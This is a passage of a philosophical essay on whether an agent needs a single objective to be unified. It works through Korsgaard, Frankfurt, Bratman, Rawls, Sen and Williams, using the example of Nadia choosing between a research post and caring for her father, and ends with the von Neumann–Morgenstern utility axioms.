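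A rational egoist can fairly object that neither man follows the egoistic principle. The miser maximises money, and the tyrannical man probably doesn't maximise anything, whereas Nadia's total includes every desire at its full weight. But a desire can be fully weighted in the calculation and still go unsatisfied, as Nadia's desire for the post does. Korsgaard compares such a desire to a person whose happiness others sacrifice for the greater good, and says that it too "seems to have some right to protest". If Nadia copes by leaving the institute's letters unopened, for fear of what she might do if she read them, she is to that extent in the miser's position. She is not in that position if she has thought about the post and accepted that her desire for it should give way.

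### Combat and constitution

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (1999) takes from Plato the idea that a soul, like a city, has a constitution. She contrasts this with what she calls the combat model, which the abstract of a 2008 reprint attributes to Hume. In the combat model, reason and passion are separate sources of motivation that struggle for control, and the person does whatever the winning side favours. In the constitutional model, desire proposes an action and reason accepts or rejects it. The resulting act belongs to the whole person because it came about through this procedure, whereas a movement caused by some force in her would be only an event.

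Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009), illustrates the idea with a political example. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology, the pundit speaks only as an individual. If the foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada is making it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister the job of speaking for the country on foreign affairs. The minister doesn't have to be more powerful than the pundit. In the same way, reason's decision counts as the person's own because of reason's role in a constitution that also has a place for desire, not merely because reason was stronger than desire.

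Both models can account for the same action, since Nadia might stay at home either because two desires overpowered a third or because she had made it her rule to go by the total. But only the constitutional model fits the man who goes to the dentist while still fearing the drill more than the toothache, and anyone who really follows the egoistic principle must be able to do the same. Egoists do not always see it that way. Korsgaard attributes to them a picture in which it is as if the intensities of all the desires in the maximum compossible set added up to one desire for the whole set, so intense that it "transmutes into normative force". That combined desire would still win only by being stronger than the others, as in the combat model.

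### The argument against particularistic willing

A constitution consists of rules, and Korsgaard argues that nobody can act without a rule of some kind. Her argument concerns maxims, which state what a person will do and for what end, for example "I will stay at home in order to look after my father". Particularistic willing would be willing a maxim for this occasion alone, without taking it to bear on any other. Both Garnett and Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, set out the argument, which goes roughly as follows.

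1. Human beings can step back from their desires and ask which of them to act on. When Nadia's desires conflict, she therefore needs some basis for choosing.
2. Nadia regards the choice as her own doing. She does not think of herself as a spectator at a battle between the post and the quartet.
3. She can regard it as her own only if she identifies with the principle on which she chooses. If the principle were just a third force that happened to join in on one side, she would still be a spectator.
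4. A principle covers other cases of the same kind. Someone who wills for this occasion alone has no principle to identify with, and can identify only with whatever desire she is acting on.
5. Nothing then distinguishes her from her desires. She is "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
6. An action needs an agent who causes it, and a heap of impulses is not an agent. So particularistic willing is not willing at all.

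Korsgaard calls the principle "provisionally universal", meaning that Nadia may revise it when she meets a case she had not thought of. The principle also need not be moral. Korsgaard separates the categorical imperative, which requires only maxims that one can will as universal laws, from the moral law, which requires maxims that all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system. She means her argument to establish only the categorical imperative, and she allows that someone who does whatever he feels like, simply because he feels like it, has a universal principle. "Maximise the satisfaction of my desires" is at least as general. So if the argument works, the maximiser can be more than a heap of impulses, because she has a principle of choice.

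Garnett doubts that the argument works. Step 3 depends on a difference between a principle and a desire about one's desires. Nadia might want to be moved by her concern for her father, and she might experience that want as expressing who she is, which is what identifying with a desire means. Korsgaard could reply that Nadia has stopped reflecting too early, because she could also step back from this want and ask whether to endorse it. But Nadia could step back from a principle in the same way. Korsgaard has elsewhere proposed to end this regress with principles that anyone must follow in order to act at all. As Garnett says, that does not help here, because the argument was supposed to prove that such principles exist. In practice, people stop reflecting when they have to and act on whatever they have not yet stepped back from.

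The philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a case that poses a problem for step 4. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she finds that she cannot, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She has not changed her mind about the reasons. She also doesn't think that other mothers should do the same, or that she would do the same with a later child. Korsgaard objects that a person in such a case can only be thinking "I am the one who acts on the desire I am acting on now", which is empty. Garnett replies that a child can know that his blanket is one among many and still want only this one.

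The mother is clearly acting, and keeping the child seems to express her more fully than signing would have. If so, a person can be the author of an action without having a rule for it. That equally weakens Korsgaard's case for principles and any claim that people need a single objective to have a will.

### The missing principle

Korsgaard does not think maximising could be the principle that makes someone an agent. In a passage of *Self-Constitution* that Cummiskey quotes, she calls the maximisation of satisfaction over time "a substantive end, not a formal one". A substantive principle gives people a particular aim, whereas a formal principle describes what they must do to aim at anything. Korsgaard compares formal principles to English grammar. Speaking English consists in being guided by its rules, but the rules do not supply a topic. Taking the means to one's ends is also formal, since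 a person who did not try to bring something about would merely be wishing for it. The greatest total satisfaction is more like a topic, because a person can will other things instead. A composer who wrecks his health and his marriage to finish a symphony may be foolish, but he is certainly willing something.

She thinks balancing one's projects has a better claim to be formal, because without it a person would be a mere heap of projects, however firmly they stuck to each one. Nadia would give no thought to her music while nursing her father, or to him while rehearsing. To be one person throughout, she has to take account of each project while she is busy with another.

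But taking account of all three projects does not determine what she should do, even if none of them is wrong. The means-end principle applies only once she has settled on an end. The categorical imperative rules out maxims that she could not will as laws, and hers all pass. Neither principle determines how she should combine ends that she cannot achieve together. Korsgaard calls a principle that would do so "the missing principle". This gap differs from the one Hubin disputes, which concerns whether reason has to direct people to adopt ends at all.

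Prudence seems the obvious candidate to fill the gap, and much of the appeal of maximising is that it seems to provide what is missing. But Korsgaard points out that an imperative to put happiness before every other end would fit awkwardly into Kant's scheme. It would command the same end whatever else a person wanted, whereas hypothetical imperatives depend on what she wills. It would also have to give way to morality, so it would lack the unconditional force of a categorical imperative.

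Cummiskey regards the gap as a serious problem for Korsgaard's own account. If neither of her formal principles provides a way to combine one's ends, it is unclear where the supposed requirement to have a unified self comes from. It is also unclear how reason can help anyone choose between permissible ends, which is most of what people deliberate about. The maximiser at least has a procedure for combining ends and choosing between them.

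### Jeremy's evening

Korsgaard's view also seems to make irrational action impossible. If an action has to follow the principles of practical reason to count as an action, nobody can act against them. She answers that agency comes in degrees. A house has to provide shelter, but one with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one, until it has decayed into a heap of bricks. Likewise, a person can determine her own actions partly and defectively, for example by willing an end and then shrinking from the means.

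People tend to hide these partial failures from themselves. Korsgaard observes that someone who acts oddly under post-hypnotic suggestion will, when asked why, make up a plausible story and believe it. She thinks an addict who tells himself that the drug will do no harm just this once is doing much the same. On her view, his will fails first and he then makes up the excuse, whereas the instrumental egoist has to suppose that a mistaken belief misled him. If she is right, a person's sincere belief that they acted for a reason is weak evidence that the action was their own.

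Garnett finds the appeal to degrees promising but cannot see how it fits the argument against particularistic willing. According to that argument, people identify either with a principle or with their impulses, with no obvious middle ground. Korsgaard bases her scale on how well different principles unify the people who hold them. She says the purpose of a constitution is to unify the soul, so a defective one leads to disunity and to that extent undercuts agency.

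Garnett thinks the subject has changed here, from whether a person has a constitution to whether she has a good one. The earlier argument, if sound, shows that everyone who acts needs some constitution, but not that everyone who acts is trying to have the kind of unity that only a good constitution brings. Perhaps some agents are unified and some are not, just as some are agile and some are clumsy.

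"Unity" can also mean several things, and a lack of it in one sense need not be a defect. The members of a terrorist organisation may share one ideology but be scattered and have no common structure. The architect Frank Gehry designed his house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash, and this does not make it a defective house. Republican constitutions divide power on purpose. To justify her scale, Korsgaard would have to show that the unity the best people have is the same unity anyone needs to act.

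Korsgaard's most developed example of a badly unified agent is Jeremy, a college student with what Plato would call a democratic soul. In *Anarchic Souls* (2013), Johnstone argues that such a person is ruled by a succession of desires of every kind, not just by the appetites. Jeremy sits down to study for an exam, feels restless and goes for a walk. He enters a shop to look at a book he saw in the window, but before he finds it he meets his friend Neil, who invites him to a bar. He orders a beer, gets a headache from the noise and leaves before it arrives. He gets home in too much pain to study.

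Each impulse undid the one before it, so Jeremy lacked unity of execution that evening. Garnett asks what else was wrong with him. Jeremy always follows his principle, which is to act on his strongest inclination of the moment. He doesn't even violate the means-end principle, because he has given up the end of studying by the time he leaves his desk. He does lack commitment to any particular end. But Korsgaard's tyrant, who pursues power and lets nothing divert him, has more of that commitment than anyone, and Korsgaard considers the tyrant less unified than Jeremy. Her ideal is the just person, who will reconsider any commitment if the circumstances call for it, and would break a promise if the survival of the world depended on it. The just person is unconditionally committed only to her principle, and the same is true of Jeremy.

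In Garnett's retelling, the book is a rare edition that Jeremy has been hoping to give his father, and Jeremy is in love with Neil. He now has three projects that matter to him. Each time they conflict, he stops to think and makes a sensible choice, but he still comes home with a headache, no book and no work done. A person who fits Korsgaard's description of the just person could have an evening like this.

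Korsgaard could reply that the two Jeremys differ in what they would do on other evenings. The just one had bad luck and would normally have finished his work, while the distracted one can be diverted by any shop window he passes. This is a reasonable answer, and it allows unity to come in degrees. But it measures unity by how reliably a person's principle enables him to carry out what he starts. By that measure, a prudent maximiser and a competent tyrant are both highly unified.

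So degrees of unity do not explain why the tyrant should rank last. Plato had less trouble with this because his tyrannical man is incompetent as well as wicked, but a disciplined tyrant is harder to place there. The best reason to deny that he is unified is probably that nothing he learned could lead him to reconsider his pursuit of power. He has only one project, so he is not a heap of projects, but he is no more distinct from that project than a heap is from its contents. Yet if he has reflected on his love of power and decided to stand by it, Korsgaard needs to explain why it is not his own.

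### Whether an evil person can be an agent

In *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, Rose-Barry (2017) objects that a theory of all action must allow for evil actions and evil people, and that Korsgaard's does not. Rose-Barry argues that if constituting oneself is the key to agency, we must abandon the Platonic and Kantian elements of Korsgaard's theory.

The difficulty is greatest at the bottom of Korsgaard's scale. On her view, the worse a person's constitution is, the less of an agent there is to be the author of anything, whereas people usually think that an evil person is fully the author of the terrible things he does. Because agency comes in degrees, she can say that a man who spends years planning to poison his wife does act. But she seems committed to saying that he is less the author of the murder than his honest neighbour is of mowing the lawn, and the poisoner's patience and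 forethought suggest otherwise.

She might answer that defective agents can still be to blame, just as we blame a builder for a bad house. But a competent builder can still cut corners, and we blame him because he existed, with his skills, before the house did. An agent who constitutes himself through his actions is both builder and house. If he is badly constituted, it is hard to see how there could have been much of an agent to blame. The claim that agency comes in degrees therefore answers the charge that evil action is impossible, but not the suspicion that the theory gives evil people too little responsibility for what they do.

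### A maximising principle as the constitution

Cummiskey accepts nearly all of Korsgaard's argument but asks why the principle that unifies a self could not be a maximising one. The candidate is consequentialism, which judges actions by how much good they bring about for everyone, not just the agent. A consequentialist applies her principle on every occasion, so she does not will particularistically. The principle can also be made universal, because there would be more good if everyone followed it.

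The complaint that maximising is substantive does not settle the matter either, because it excludes ends that someone assumes before she starts to reason but not ends that correct reasoning requires her to adopt. Kant thought that one's own perfection and the happiness of others were ends of the second kind. Cummiskey sees nothing in Korsgaard's argument so far that would prevent people from promoting these as effectively as possible. Kant also held that stricter duties limit how far we may promote them, but a Kantian has to show that they do.

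Korsgaard also argues from honesty with oneself. A utilitarian is supposed to value truth only so far as it is useful, but to find out whether a truth is useful to her, she must tell herself the truth about its usefulness. So truth comes before utility in her own case, and utility can't be the basic principle that unifies her. Cummiskey replies that this argument is about how to deliberate and doesn't settle what makes an action right.

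Cummiskey adds that having a coherent self may require losing some of the truth. Jill Price, who remembers her own life in extraordinary detail, writes that most people make a story of their lives by remembering selectively and forgetting an enormous amount, which she has not been able to do. Her case suggests that a truthful record of one's life is not enough to make one feel like a single person. It does not refute Korsgaard, because forgetting things is different from deceiving oneself about them.

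Korsgaard could say that a maximising principle partly unifies a person and that a better principle would do so more fully. This does little to answer Cummiskey, who asks whether a maximiser could be fully unified. To compare the two principles, Korsgaard would have to say how the better one combines a person's ends, which is what the missing principle was supposed to do.

This defence helps Nadia less than it would help a utilitarian, because it depends on an end that reason requires, and her greatest personal satisfaction is not one if the objections to rational egoism are sound. Her principle is general enough for the categorical imperative, but Korsgaard gives an example in which two people with universal principles are still at war. They want the same object, and each thinks he has a reason to shoot the other to get it. Each can consistently admit that the other has just as good a reason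 to shoot him, and conclude that he had better shoot first. Korsgaard thinks that someone who treats her reasons as private in this way can also end up at war with her own future self, like Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, who binds his older self by contract.

### What the prudent maximiser has

Suppose Nadia adopts the total as her rule and follows it. As long as the weights of her desires stay the same, the rule ranks her options consistently, which gives her unity of choice on each of these views. It should also spare her evenings like Jeremy's. Plato would question whether she can keep following the rule, since desires that a person has suppressed only through fear may break out when it is safe. None of the views guarantees her unity over time, because her rule is to satisfy her desires, and following it does not stop them from changing.

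Plato and Korsgaard disagree mainly about how far a person ruled by one objective is the author of her actions. If she resembles the miser, Plato would deny that she is their author, even if she had won over her other desires, because her reason would still be working for a goal that her desires had set. Korsgaard can allow her a fair amount of authorship, more than Jeremy has, because she stands back from the desire of the moment and acts on a principle. She would still have less than the just person.

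If Garnett's criticism is right, however, Korsgaard has shown at most that an agent needs some general principle, and Nadia has one. On Cummiskey's argument, a maximiser can have complete authorship of her actions, provided that reason requires the end she maximises. Rose-Barry's objection is more favourable to Nadia. If a thoroughly evil person can have full authorship of his actions without having any end that reason requires, it would be strange to deny it to Nadia when she stays at home because doing so satisfies more of her desires.

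## What could unite an agent other than a single objective?

Korsgaard's principles leave Nadia without a way to combine ends she cannot achieve together, and maximising is attractive partly because it provides one. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argues that this attraction has misled moral philosophers and that a person can be unified without a single objective. Harry Frankfurt, Michael Bratman and Amartya Sen each describe something else that might unify an agent: respectively, taking sides among one's desires, making plans, and ranking one's own rankings.

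### The attraction of a dominant end

For Rawls, a person's good consists in carrying out a rational plan of life. A rational person prefers one plan to another if it achieves everything the other does and more, or if it is more likely to achieve the same things. These rules, which he calls counting principles, sometimes begin to apply once people describe their aims more fully. Someone who cannot choose between Paris and Rome for a holiday may realise that she mainly wants to study certain styles of art, and that Paris is better for all of them. But if she wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum, she may still be unable to choose. Rawls thinks people eventually face aims they cannot compare, and simply have to decide which plan they prefer.

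A dominant end, to which all other ends are subordinate, would spare them this. All deliberation would then be about means, every chain of reasons would finish at the same point, and only lack of information or difficulty in calculating could stop a person from finding the right answer. According to Rawls, someone who believes in a dominant end is looking for a procedure that a person can follow herself, that applies to every choice, and that is sure to lead to the best result if she knows enough and can calculate correctly. Nobody has such a procedure. Tossing a coin works for any choice but is rarely rational, and the habits of deliberation people learn from their culture may be far from the best.

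Rawls argues that happiness cannot be the dominant end, because a person is happy when her plan is going well and she has good reason to expect that to continue, so she needs a plan first. He calls happiness an inclusive end, one that takes in and orders many aims without being a further aim alongside them. Wealth, power and fame are definite enough to serve as dominant ends, but he thinks it inhuman to care about one of them so much that nothing else could moderate the pursuit. Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, made the service of God the sole test, so that a person should prefer health to sickness, or riches to poverty, only as far as doing so serves God. Rawls thinks this seems less extreme than it is because God's intentions are often unclear, and believers trying to work them out have to balance competing principles like everyone else.

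### Pleasure by elimination

Rawls reconstructs hedonism as an attempt to rescue the idea of a dominant end. The hedonist assumes that rational choice needs such an end, rules out happiness as circular and external goals as fanatical, and is left with agreeable feeling. Pleasure seems measurable, since feelings have an intensity and a duration. Pursuing it also does not tie people to any particular way of life, because they find it in almost anything. Rawls thinks Sidgwick made pleasure the final standard largely for these reasons.

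Pleasure is hard to define. If it is a definite quality that smelling roses, tasting chocolate and having one's affection returned all share, Nadia could in theory measure it, but a life devoted to it would be as unbalanced as a life devoted to money. Sidgwick instead defined pleasure as feeling that a person apprehends as desirable or, when comparing, preferable. Pursuing pleasure in this sense is no longer strange, but Nadia can't use it to work out what to prefer, because she has to know her preferences to know what gives her more of it.

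Even definite pleasures vary in ways that are hard to compare. Aristotle's good man would rather have a short period of intense pleasure than a long one of mild enjoyment, and Petrarch said that a thousand pleasures were not worth one pain. Both applied a standard they could not have got from the feelings themselves.

Rawls concedes that someone who subordinates everything to one end breaks none of the counting principles. He objects that people care about many different kinds of thing, and that a person with a dominant end distorts herself "for the sake of system". A hedonist has to regard his talents, body and attachments merely as means of producing pleasant experiences. If Nadia were a hedonist, she would value her father and her quartet only for the pleasure they gave her, and she should drop both if she found a better source of it.

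It is less clear that this counts against the egoistic principle. Nadia's total of 8 consists of care and the quartet themselves, not an amount of feeling. If she values both for their own sake and uses the total only to sum up what she has decided, it is more like an inclusive end, and there is nothing inhuman about it. But then she has to decide before she can do the sum. She could instead take the weights from something independent of her decision, such as how intensely she feels each desire. That would give her a procedure, but intensity of feeling would then settle everything, which is close to what Rawls finds unbalanced in hedonism.

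### A plan within the bounds of justice

Rawls starts from what is right instead of from a single good. He argues that principles of justice are those that free and equal people would agree on if they did not know their own aims or their place in society. These principles limit the plans a person may adopt. Within the limits, she chooses with what he calls deliberative rationality, which means reflecting carefully on the relevant facts and likely consequences. Her unity shows in the coherence of her plan, and it rests on a higher-order desire to follow the principles of rational choice in ways that justice allows.

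This still gives her no formula, but Rawls thinks she doesn't need one. Other people's rights do not depend on which permissible plan she picks. If she has chosen carefully, succeeds, and finds the life worthwhile, nobody has grounds to say she should have done something else. She can also draw on patterns of life that people have tried out in families, professions and other associations, sometimes for generations.

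Nadia would therefore first ask what she owes to her father, the quartet and the institute. If she promised her father she would stay, that probably settles the matter. If she owes nobody a particular answer, she can try to reshape her aims so that they fit together, perhaps by asking the institute for a shorter visit. If that fails, she decides, and either choice could be rational. A coherent plan gives her unity of execution. It also gives her a claim to authorship, because on this view she chooses her ends rather than getting her identity from one of them. She has less unity of choice than the maximiser, since she need not rank every option.

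Rawls denies that this makes justice the dominant end, because a person can meet the demands of justice and then get on with other things, whereas she can never finish maximising pleasure. That seems right about Nadia, whose obligations leave most of her year open. He is less convincing when he says that the conception of right already provides "the essential unity of the self". A scrupulously just person could drift through an evening like Jeremy's, and a burglar could follow a coherent plan for decades. Justice limits what Nadia may plan, but the coherence has to come from her planning. Pawlett Howell also argues that Rawls's account of being rational does not fit his account of being a unified person.

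### Taking sides

In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that a person is someone with desires about which of his desires should move him to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If a person's higher-order desires conflict so badly that he cannot side with any of his ordinary ones, he becomes, in Frankfurt's words, a "helpless bystander to the forces that move him". Peter Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, illustrates this with someone who wishes he were both more conservative and more radical, and who is torn whenever he reads a left-wing politician's post.

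Suppose Nadia wants the post partly because her sister once told her she would never get one. The maximiser asks how strong this desire is, whereas Frankfurt would have Nadia ask whether she wants to act on it. She might identify with her interest in the research and treat the rivalry as something that merely goes on inside her. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe identifying with a desire as accepting it. This does not require approving of it, and the notes point out that people can identify with desires they consider trivial.

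But why should a desire about desires represent Nadia any more than her other desires do? In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters describes a possible regress. If her ordinary desires need the backing of second-order ones, those may need the backing of third-order ones, and so on. Frankfurt came to think that a decision could stop the regress. A person can commit herself to a desire in the same way that someone who has checked a sum several times eventually stops, confident that another check would give the same answer. Later he appealed to satisfaction, by which he meant only the absence of any tendency to change how things stand in oneself. Since satisfaction is not a further attitude, it needs no backing from a higher one.

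Frankfurt called a person who has settled her conflicts in this way wholehearted. Nadia can be wholehearted about staying at home and still feel drawn to the post, as long as she firmly sides with her desire to stay. If she sides with both desires, she is ambivalent. Scanlon observes that over twenty-five years Frankfurt moved from asking when a desire is a person's own to recommending wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health. These are separate issues, because staying might be Nadia's own act even if she would be happier undivided.

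Frankfurt offers unity of authorship. Nadia could be wholehearted about her father in March and about the post in September, and wholeheartedness won't help her keep her diary. She could also be wholehearted about maximising her total satisfaction, but then her wholeheartedness, not the policy's single objective, would make the policy hers. Frankfurt accepted that a wicked person can be wholehearted, so he avoids Rose-Barry's objection that Korsgaard makes evil people too little the authors of what they do.

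The weak point in Frankfurt's account is satisfaction. If Nadia's relatives wore her down until she no longer minded giving up the post, she might have no tendency to change anything. Frankfurt required satisfaction to arise from a person's appreciation of her own condition, which excludes some such cases but doesn't obviously exclude one where Nadia fully understands that she has been too tired to object.

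### Plans that stay settled

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that people settle some matters in advance because they have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. He argues that an intention is more than a strong desire. Nadia can rationally want both the post and the quartet, but she cannot rationally intend to have both if she believes she can't. Once she intends something, she has to work out the means in time, and she normally treats the matter as closed unless she learns something new.

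If Nadia decides in January to stay, she declines the post and does not redo the calculation whenever a friend at the institute writes. Her plan is sketchy at first, and she fills it in as she goes. She has to choose between rehearsing on Tuesdays and on Thursdays, which any calculation of utility would score the same. She picks Tuesdays, books a carer for her father, and then turns down other invitations for Tuesday evenings. If her father recovers in May, she has a reason to reconsider.

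Planning supplies unity of execution more directly than anything Rawls or Frankfurt describes, and some unity over time as long as Nadia sticks to her plans. It does not guarantee authorship, since the addict who organises his money and friendships around the drug plans very well. Bratman later tried to account for authorship with policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Nadia might adopt a policy of giving the rivalry with her sister no weight in decisions about her career. Bratman argues that such a policy represents her own standpoint because it connects her thoughts and actions over many years, and such connections are part of what makes her the same person throughout. This is also an answer to Frankfurt's regress, because the policy gets its authority from its role in her life and not from a higher-order desire.

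Bratman worried that if deciding to do something created a reason to do it, people could justify any foolish act by first planning it. He therefore defended the stability of plans mainly by its benefits to agents with limited time and attention. A maximiser can accept this defence and treat planning as a way to maximise when calculation takes too much time or effort. Bratman and the maximiser disagree when Nadia can see, without any effort, that abandoning her plan would do slightly better. The maximiser tells her to abandon it. Bratman now holds that someone who governs her own life also has reason to keep her plans coherent over time, which would count in favour of carrying on.

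### Ranking one's rankings

Economists often give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what she ought to do and her choices. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argues that one ordering cannot represent all of these, and that someone who had no use for the distinctions between them would be rather a fool.

Amartya Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. A person who feels sick on hearing that others are being tortured has sympathy for them, and helping them may also help her. If she feels no worse off but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, her concern is commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose what they expect to be worse for themselves, so their choices no longer reveal their welfare.

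To make room for this, Sen proposes that people rank their rankings. Suppose the institute also offers Nadia a visit of half a year. She might have four rankings of her options:

| What the ranking represents | Nadia's order |
|---|---|
| What she thinks morally best | stay, half-year, full year |
| What she would actually choose | half-year, stay, full year |
| Her welfare, including her feelings about her father | half-year, full year, stay |
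| Her welfare, ignoring those feelings | full year, half-year, stay |

She can then rank these four, perhaps in the order the table lists them. This ranking of rankings, or meta-ranking, represents her actual choices as falling short of her ideal but better than pure self-interest would be. A single ordering with the moral option at the top could not represent that. A meta-ranking can also describe an addict who is better off with heroin given his present tastes but would prefer not to have those tastes. A meta-ranking need not be complete, and Sen expected many to be incomplete.

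Like Frankfurt, Sen holds that people can evaluate their own motives, but in his account they assess whole orderings rather than single desires. This shows Nadia how far her choices are from the ones she would like to make, but does not by itself unify her. If she brought her choices into line with the ranking she puts first, they would be unified under an ordering she endorses, which is more than consistency. Sen does not try to explain why the meta-ranking, rather than some craving, represents her own standpoint, so to be the author of her choices she would still need something like Frankfurt's wholeheartedness or Bratman's policies.

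### A richer objective

The maximiser can reply that none of this competes with a single objective, because the objective can include it. Suppose that the quartet disbands in June and the institute renews its offer. Staying would give Nadia only 4, from caring for her father, and the post would give her 6. She stays because she had planned to. The maximiser says that keeping to her plan must be worth something to her. If it is worth 3, staying scores 7, and she has maximised. He can treat wholeheartedness and endorsement the same way. He can represent justice by a penalty so large that nothing outweighs it, at least when there are finitely many options. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that when justice and personal benefit can both vary continuously, no ordinary utility function can give one strict priority over the other. A maximiser could use an ordered pair of numbers instead.

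This reply can be tested if the maximiser fixes the value of plan-keeping in advance. If he sets it at 3, he has to predict that Nadia will leave for a post worth 8, and he could be wrong. The reply becomes empty if he adjusts the figure after every choice, because almost any behaviour fits some utility function.

Even a well-behaved utility function that fits a person's choices can misdescribe what they want. Suppose Nadia and the quartet's cellist must each decide whether to practise a difficult new piece. If both practise, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, the one who practises gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by not practising, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both practise than if neither does. They might therefore act as if they most wanted to practise together. Someone who inferred their utilities from this behaviour would conclude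 that each ranks practising together first, although each would get more by letting the other practise alone. Sen discusses cases with this structure, known as the prisoner's dilemma, and thinks that cooperative players may be more sophisticated than the theory allows. In *Conclusion*, a chapter on Sen's critique of self-interest, Peacock reports that Sen refuses to posit any goal underlying such a person's choices.

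Some players may value cooperation for itself. But to explain their choice this way, a defender of maximisation needs evidence beyond the choice itself, such as what the players say about cooperation or how they feel when the other player lets them down.

The redescription also reverses the order of explanation. The maximiser gave Nadia's plan a value of 3 because she had made it and kept to it, so that value doesn't explain her decision to stay. Rawls similarly complains that the utility functions of economic theory record the outcome of a person's deliberations without showing how she ordered her preferences or giving her a procedure to follow. The function would also be the same for a wholehearted Nadia and an ambivalent one who made identical choices. It therefore captures unity of choice but leaves out authorship, which Frankfurt was trying to explain.

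A bolder maximiser would say that Nadia really aims at the richer total and keeps her commitments for its sake. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* questions whether anyone could live like this. A utilitarian would have to remember constantly that her commitments were conditional on maximising utility, and it is hard to see how she could then feel bound by them. She could avoid the difficulty by putting the total out of her mind and devoting herself to her father and her music. That may well be how a sensible maximiser would live, but it would then be mainly her commitments that held her life together.

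### Doubts about unity as an ideal

All these proposals assume that a unified self is worth having. Bernard Williams gave a reason to doubt this in his 1965 paper *Ethical Consistency*. If Nadia discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true, she tends to become less sure of at least one of them. If she discovers that she can't satisfy both of two desires, she may still want what she gave up, and regret missing out on it, while being certain that she chose correctly. Williams thought that moral claims were like desires in this way. Someone who rightly breaks a promise to deal with an emergency may still owe an apology. So Nadia's reasoning can be complete even if she still wants the post she turned down.

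Her regret also counts against the hedonist's version of the single objective. If the post mattered to her only as a source of pleasure, and she got more pleasure at home, she would have no more to regret than someone who gives up six pounds for eight. Her regret makes sense if the post offered something she could not get from her father or chamber music. A maximiser whose objective includes more than pleasure can accept this, since the option with the highest total can still lack something valuable.

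Defenders of ambivalence go further than Williams and question wholeheartedness itself. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticises it as a model of personal integrity, arguing that treating a harmonious self as healthy and a consistent will as an ethical ideal has serious drawbacks. David Velleman illustrates one such drawback with Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, the man was ill because he had disowned his hatred, and he needed to accept that he felt both. If he had sided firmly with the love, he would have continued to disown the hatred. Plato's miser, who holds down his other appetites by force, has a similar problem.

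Full unity may not be possible. In his lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traces inner division to the ability to stand back from oneself and supervise one's desires, and says that the disorders it exposes people to are "nearly impossible to avoid". But a person can't become wholehearted without this ability, because she needs it to take sides among her desires. If Frankfurt is right, her wholeheartedness is therefore constantly at risk.

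Frankfurt's defenders can answer that wholeheartedness does not require denying a desire. The Rat Man could admit that he hated his father and still refuse to endorse the hatred. They can add that serious ambivalence harms the person who has it. If Nadia accepts the post on Monday, withdraws on Tuesday and asks for it back on Wednesday, she will probably lose the post, the quartet's patience and much of her father's trust.

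The first of these answers shows that wholeheartedness is less repressive than its critics suppose, but it does not show that Nadia has to choose a side. She may think that a life of research and a life at home are both fully hers, and she may be right. The drawbacks of wavering give her a reason to seek unity of execution, which she can get by making a plan and keeping to it, even if she remains ambivalent about what she has given up.

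## Does consistent choice show that there is one agent?

A maximiser can include Nadia's plans and promises in a richer objective only if her choices fit some utility function. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences fit a utility function if they meet four conditions. Their theorem is a large part of why economists and computer scientists treat a consistent chooser as a single agent with a single goal.

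### Four conditions on preference

The theorem is about lotteries, which give a probability to each of several outcomes. A certain outcome is a lottery in which one probability is 1. "X ≿ Y" means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and "X ≻ Y" means the agent strictly prefers X to Y. "pX + (1 − p)Z" is the lottery that yields X with probability p and otherwise yields Z. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) states the conditions, or axioms, roughly as follows.

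- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z whenever p is between 0 and 1. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change the preference.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

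An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns every outcome a number such that X ≿ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y. Levine notes that au + b, for any positive a, represents the same preferences as u. The unit and the zero are therefore arbitrary, as on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Nadia needed a true zero to add the strengths of her desires together, and the theorem does not provide one.

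### Building the function from choices

Suppose Nadia would most like the half-year visit to the institute, then staying at home, then the full year. Let the half-year have a utility of 1 and the full year a utility of 0. As before, the utility of staying at home comes from the gamble on the other two that she finds exactly as good. By continuity, she prefers the gamble at some chance of the half-year and prefers staying at home at some lower chance, so the institute can narrow the range until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at a 70 per cent chance, staying at home has a utility of 0.7.

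That number predicts choices she has never made. Suppose she must choose between two lotteries:

- G: a 50 per cent chance of staying at home and a 50 per cent chance of the full year
- H: a 30 per cent chance of the half-year and a 70 per cent chance of the full year

She is indifferent between staying at home and a 70 per cent chance of the half-year, so she can replace staying at home with that lottery. G then gives her a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 per cent chance of the half-year, more than H's 30 per cent. If she chooses H, she breaks at least one of the axioms.

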